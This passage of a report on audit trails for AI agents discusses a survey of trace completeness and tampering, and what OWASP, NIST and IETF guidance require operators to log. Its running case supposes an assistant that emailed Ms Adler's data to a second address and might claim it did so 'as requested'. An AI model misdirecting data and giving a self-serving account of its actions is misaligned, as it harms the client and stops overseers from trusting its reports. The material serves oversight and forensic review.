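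The survey found no agreed measure of trace completeness either. Missing events can't be counted from the trace itself, so Wang and colleagues suggest testing a tracing system against a reference system built to record everything. The insurer's comparison of gateway and application records is a rougher substitute.

They also found little reporting of protection against tampering. The descriptions of the tracing systems they compared mention no signatures or similar safeguards, though a system may have safeguards that its paper omits. The hash chains described above are mostly recent proposals, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that a tracing product includes one.

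The survey by Wang and colleagues started from 15 chosen works and followed citations, so it may have missed research that those works don't lead to. No second person independently checked how they classified each work. Many of the preprints concern runtime security and monitoring, so the evidence is weakest in the areas most relevant to a leak investigation.

A review report can use the survey's distinction between links recorded by the instrumentation, links inferred afterwards by a person or model, and links that rest only on the agent's own account. In Ms Adler's case, the parent link from S6 to S1 is recorded, while the link from D2 to the second address is an inference that replays can test. If the assistant said it had copied the firm in "as requested", that would be the weakest evidence of the three because it would be the assistant's own account. A tamper-proof trace would protect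 all three from later changes but would not make the inference or the explanation correct.

### What OWASP and NIST ask operators to record

Zhao compared guidance current in September 2026. OWASP's *Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026* is the most specific about tool calls. Its entry on tool misuse recommends logging the arguments that determine a call's effect, such as an email's recipient. A log that followed this advice would contain the second address in S6.

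The two NIST drafts in Zhao's comparison don't give operators a similar list. AI 300-1 covers documentation of datasets and models and leaves whole systems to future work. AI 200-2 is about evaluation. Both were initial public drafts, so the final versions may differ.

A draft from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, requires tamper-evident audit records with at least seven listed fields. These include the action the agent requested, but not its arguments. An operator that recorded only those fields could show that the assistant had called `send_email` for Ms Adler, but not where the email went.
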